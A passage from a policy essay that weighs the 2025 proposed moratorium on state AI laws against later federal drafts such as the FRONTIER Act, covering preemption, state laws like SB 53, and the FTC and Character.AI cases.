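It is much harder to say whether the moratorium would have blocked Tennessee's ELVIS Act. The act bans voice copying by any technology, but legislators passed it because AI had made such copying easy. It would probably have survived under Obernolte's test. Under the bill's wording, Tennessee could have argued that the act treats an AI clone and a spliced recording alike, and a company could have replied that splicing is not a comparable function. Americans for Responsible Innovation rated the loss of the act as "possible", which seems right. Any part of the act that carried a criminal penalty would have survived in either case. The exception for criminal penalties should also have saved a Virginia law that makes it a crime to use synthetic media to defraud or defame someone, although the group rated that law as at risk too.

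State privacy laws would probably have survived only in part. Frazier and Thierer expected the moratorium to leave general rights over personal data in place and block AI-specific additions. The right to opt out of automated profiling, which Texas grants, is harder to classify because it applies whether or not the profiling uses AI. The moratorium might still have blocked it, since it covered statistical decision systems as well as AI. Texans could still have asked a company to delete their data, but they might have lost the right to keep it out of automated decisions about, for example, their housing.

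California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, after the Senate rejected the moratorium. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents. The House text would have blocked its enforcement because the ban covered future laws and, as Bullock notes, SB 53 imposes requirements specifically on AI companies. General law offers no close substitute. Consumer protection law can punish a developer for lying about safety, but it does not normally require one to publish a safety plan. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that dangers on the scale of existential risk are a matter for Congress. That is a reason to prefer federal rules, but it does not show that existing law is adequate.

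### General law in use

Regulators have since used general law against the largest AI companies. On 14 October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported the subpoenas. Each ran to more than 50 pages and sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC did not need an AI-specific law to issue them, and the moratorium would not have stopped it. But the subpoenas came after the incidents, and they gather evidence for a possible lawsuit without setting rules for what a developer must test before releasing a model.

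The lawsuits against Character.AI had a larger effect. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that several families sued the company, saying that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its chatbots. Kentucky also filed a complaint. The company sought bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) attributed the bankruptcy to high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days after the company sought protection, dozens of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with child safety and privacy.

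Other chatbot makers now have a strong reason to be careful. For these families, though, legal action came only after the harm, and bankruptcy generally halts lawsuits against a company and leaves plaintiffs to compete with other creditors for what remains. Suits like Garcia's also depend largely on state law, unlike the FTC's investigation. Such suits could have continued under Obernolte's reading of the House text, but under Venzke's, Character.AI could have asked a judge to dismiss them.

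## The reply that a pause would give Congress time

Supporters also argued that, even if older law did not cover every harm, nobody yet knew which AI rules were worth having, and premature rules could do lasting damage to a young industry. They therefore wanted lawmakers to observe a learning period, a fixed time in which lawmakers hold back new rules while a technology develops.

Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, put this case to a House working group on 3 April, five weeks before the House text appeared. He expected a pause to give small firms and open-source developers room to grow, and to let policymakers find out which of the problems they feared were real. He preferred that Congress permanently override state AI rules, but offered the pause as an alternative because it was "unclear whether Congress could reach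 consensus" on a national framework. He thereby conceded much of the critics' third premise, that Congress was unlikely to pass a federal standard soon.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was more optimistic. Richards (2025), its policy director for technology, wrote that ten years would give Congress "breathing room" to write a targeted law. He cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a Senate plan for AI legislation and the work of the House AI task force as signs that Congress could write one. The International Center for Law & Economics also expected a pause to give time for an "evidence-based national framework to emerge".

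Thierer proposed holding back certain new rules at every level of government. The House text left Congress and federal agencies free to act, but it suspended existing state laws as well as new ones. Exempting the federal government fits the promise of a national law better, since a pause on new federal rules would have delayed that law too. But suspending existing laws goes further than a learning period requires.

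Supporters and critics also meant different things by a "national framework." Thierer's model was the internet policy of the 1990s, when Congress mostly chose to leave online businesses alone. Such a framework might impose few duties on AI companies, and critics who wanted binding rules would still have called it a vacuum.

### The size of the patchwork

Supporters counted bills to show that the need was urgent. Thierer reported more than 900 AI-related bills in the first three months of 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. Richards put the 2025 total above a thousand by early June. The International Center for Law & Economics gave a similar number for "recent years", which is too low if Thierer's figures are right.

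None of them explains what makes a bill "AI-related". The label could fit a bill that creates a study commission or limits a state agency's own use of AI, neither of which burdens a private developer. Bills that fail also impose no duties on companies. Thierer's main example of a dangerous state measure, California's SB 1047, would have regulated the largest AI models, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted only about 100 AI measures that states adopted or enacted in 2025. Even fewer imposed broad duties on private companies; the tracker Conner cited in May 2025 listed five.

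State laws on frontier models, the most advanced AI models, also turned out to be very similar. California, New York and Illinois had each passed one by July 2026, and *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes their transparency provisions as substantially identical. A developer could probably satisfy all three with much the same documents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS on laws and bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

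The wording of the bills was better evidence for Thierer's argument. Many defined terms such as "high-risk" and "consequential decisions" differently, and some differed on what counted as AI. These differences can force a company to classify the same product several ways. They matter more for hiring software or chatbots, which many states want to regulate, than for frontier models.

### What the patchwork costs

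The International Center for Law & Economics illustrates the cost of differing state rules with a figure of $98 billion to $112 billion a year, which it describes as the projected cost of having no uniform federal privacy law. The range matches a 2022 projection by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, of what state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses. It does not estimate the cost of AI laws, many of which cover only a few companies or uses, while privacy laws affect almost any business that holds customer data.

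The center also reports that regulatory costs act like a 2.5 percent tax on profits and cut innovation by 5.4 percent. Those numbers match the results of a study by the economists Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, which examined French labor rules that apply once a firm has 50 employees. The study is good evidence that regulation can discourage innovation, but it doesn't show how much state AI laws would do so.

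The argument about small firms is more convincing. A company with ten employees may need the same legal advice as one with ten thousand, so the fixed cost is a greater burden for the smaller company. Richards cites a Chamber report in which most small-business owners expected differing state laws to raise their costs. The owners had seen few such laws in force, but their forecast may still be right.

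However, the center also says that a national company must meet the strictest state's requirements everywhere. If so, the company pays to comply with one strict set of rules rather than fifty. The complaint then is mainly that California can set rules for the whole country, and an equally strict federal law would cost the company about as much. States can also spare small firms without federal help, as California did by placing the main duties of SB 53 on large developers.

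### Spaceflight and internet taxes

Thierer and the center both cite the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 as a successful learning period. The act restrained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), not the states. It stopped the agency from writing most rules protecting people aboard commercial spacecraft, but let it respond to a death, a serious injury or a dangerous near miss. The FAA kept its power to license launches and protect people on the ground. Operators also had to tell passengers about the risks and get their written consent.

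The House moratorium contained no comparable safeguards. People aboard a spacecraft have agreed to the danger, but a job applicant may not know that an AI system is evaluating them. No federal agency licensed AI models, and the moratorium had no exception that would let a state respond once a new harm had occurred. The space act therefore supports a narrow pause under an active regulator, not the moratorium the House passed.

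Thierer's other precedent, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, did restrain the states by barring taxes on internet access, as well as multiple or discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. But states that already taxed internet access could keep doing so for years, while the AI moratorium would have suspended existing laws at once. The tax act also needed no federal replacement because it deprived states of revenue, whereas preventing a state from enforcing a safety rule may leave people exposed to injury.

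Both precedents also lasted much longer than Congress first planned. The tax pause was to run for three years, but Congress kept renewing it and made it permanent in 2016. The restriction on the FAA was to end in 2012 and now runs until 2028. These extensions may have been good policy, but Congress did not use either pause to write the rules it had put off. The precedents are therefore poor evidence that an AI moratorium would have ended in a national law.

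### Whether a pause weakens the pressure on Congress

Critics such as Trahan thought a pause would slow Congress down. While states can regulate, companies that dislike differing rules have a reason to accept a federal law, even one that imposes duties on them. A moratorium would give those companies immediate relief, so they could oppose any federal bill and lose nothing if it failed, at least until the ten years were nearly over.

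Supporters replied that Congress could write a national law more easily before many states had passed their own. Once a state law is in force, they argued, the state's members of Congress defend it, and any weaker national rule looks like a loss for their constituents.

The history of federal privacy legislation gives each side some support. California passed a broad privacy law in 2018 and many other states followed, but Congress has never passed a general one. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have overridden most state privacy laws, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a California Democrat, objected that it did not guarantee Californians the protections they already had. The full House never voted on it.

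That episode is good evidence for the supporters' claim that state laws can obstruct a national one. It also weakens the critics' theory by showing that pressure from the states does not always make Congress act. But it gives even less reason to expect Congress to act without that pressure, and it strongly supports the premise that federal rules would not come soon.

There has since been a counterexample to the supporters' claim, in which a state law gave Congress a text to work from. When Obernolte and Trahan drafted federal rules for frontier models in 2026, they took some of the transparency provisions almost word for word from California's SB 53, according to Bullock.

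### Preemption without a federal standard

The effort to override state AI laws continued after the Senate's 99–1 vote. In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill. Trump urged them to do so and called for a single federal standard. On 25 November, 36 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders in opposition. They were willing to work on a federal law but, as in May, objected to losing state laws before one existed. The leaders left preemption out of the defense bill in early December. They had not released a text, so nobody outside the negotiations could tell whether it would have paired preemption with federal duties, or whether states could have set stricter ones.

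Trump then acted without Congress by signing an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous and to withhold some BEAD broadband money from states that had them. White House advisers were to draft a national framework for Congress.

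The order imposed no safety duties on AI developers, so it set neither a minimum nor a maximum standard for them. It also did not cancel any state law, because a president cannot do that by order alone. But it repeated the sequence that critics had attacked in the moratorium, since the challenges to state laws were to start before Congress had a federal standard to vote on.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

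Obernolte and Trahan released their discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would have preempted, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people and companies use AI. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* presents this division between one federal baseline for frontier development and state control over most applications as the draft's main appeal.

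Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft included a federal standard. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the main duties it would impose. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and hire federally licensed auditors to check whether the framework was adequate and whether they complied with it. Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

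For three years these rules would have been a ceiling on the regulation of AI development. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained to Roll Call that the draft turned a state floor into "a federal ceiling". J.B. Branch of Public Citizen told Gizmodo that the draft deferred to federal oversight frameworks "that do not yet exist". Branch was partly right, because audits could not begin until the government had licensed auditors, but overlooked the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents.

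Bullock thought courts would judge a state law by its practical effect on AI development, even if the state had written it as a rule about use. On that reading, the draft would almost certainly have blocked a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It might also have blocked state laws that protect children from chatbots, if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. The draft contained no child safety provisions to replace them. The vacuum objection still applied to these subjects, although the draft had a federal standard for catastrophic risk.

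Bullock judged the federal half of the draft the best framework anyone had proposed for frontier AI, but thought the whole draft, as written, would do more harm than good. He described it as a trade in which Obernolte accepted federal duties and Trahan accepted preemption. If the moratorium had passed in 2025, Obernolte would already have had preemption and less reason to offer anything for it. This is the best evidence for the critics' view that a pause would have weakened the pressure on Congress. However, state laws were not the only source of pressure in 2026. Trahan wrote that Anthropic's April announcement of its Mythos model, which had unprecedented abilities to attack computer systems, moved her to support the draft.

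### The FRONTIER Act

After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) calls it "a uniform national standard". The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk from frontier AI. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says that states would keep their generally applicable laws, laws protecting minors, and rules on how companies deploy and use AI.

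The bill therefore sets a ceiling in those three areas and leaves the rest of state AI law largely alone. It also gives the federal government stronger powers than the June draft did. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobeying the order. However, the bill's official summary mentions no end date for the preemption, which the June draft limited to three years.

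These changes won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, quotes Bullock as calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to the preemption of state safeguards and the lack of a whistleblower channel.

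King supports the bill but identifies a gap in it. The most demanding audits would apply only to developers that both earn more than $5 billion in revenue and spend at least $10 billion on development over three years. A company that spent far more than that but had not yet sold anything would be exempt. A state could require audits of such a company under a federal floor, but apparently not under this bill. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the gap would remain until Congress closed it.

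The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by September. By then, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Counting introduced bills is a poor way to measure federal law, just as counting the thousand state bills was a poor way to measure the patchwork of state laws.

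### Floor or ceiling

By September 2026, Cruz had moved from the 2025 moratorium to negotiating federal duties for AI developers, and was working on a Senate draft with Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws, which suggests a ceiling on what states could require, but the senators had not published text showing how far the override would reach.

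Many of the groups that had opposed the moratorium now focused on this question. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they asked for mandatory federal standards and independent audits as "a strong floor" that states could exceed. They also warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. In 2025 they could object that there was no federal standard, but once Congress had drafts of one, they had to argue that it should not displace state law.

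Anthropic's own proposal drew a similar complaint. Politico published the confidential bill on 16 October, after the company circulated it in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill, which would set a federal standard, would override some state laws and let the government block a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

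Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) had predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably build on the party's own framework instead of Trahan's deal with Obernolte. On 19 November, House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, but had not yet written the full bill. The act would require frontier developers to produce safety frameworks and incident reports, and would give the government emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and says that states could adopt stronger protections.

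Meanwhile, the executive branch had begun to act without a new law. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary federal review program for new frontier models. Later that month the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock argues that Congress needs to legislate because such decisions were improvised case by case, without due process for the company. The federal government could therefore intervene forcefully without a federal standard, but companies had no settled rules to follow.

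None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, seventeen months after the Senate vote. If the House moratorium had taken effect with the rest of the budget bill, it would have had more than eight years left.
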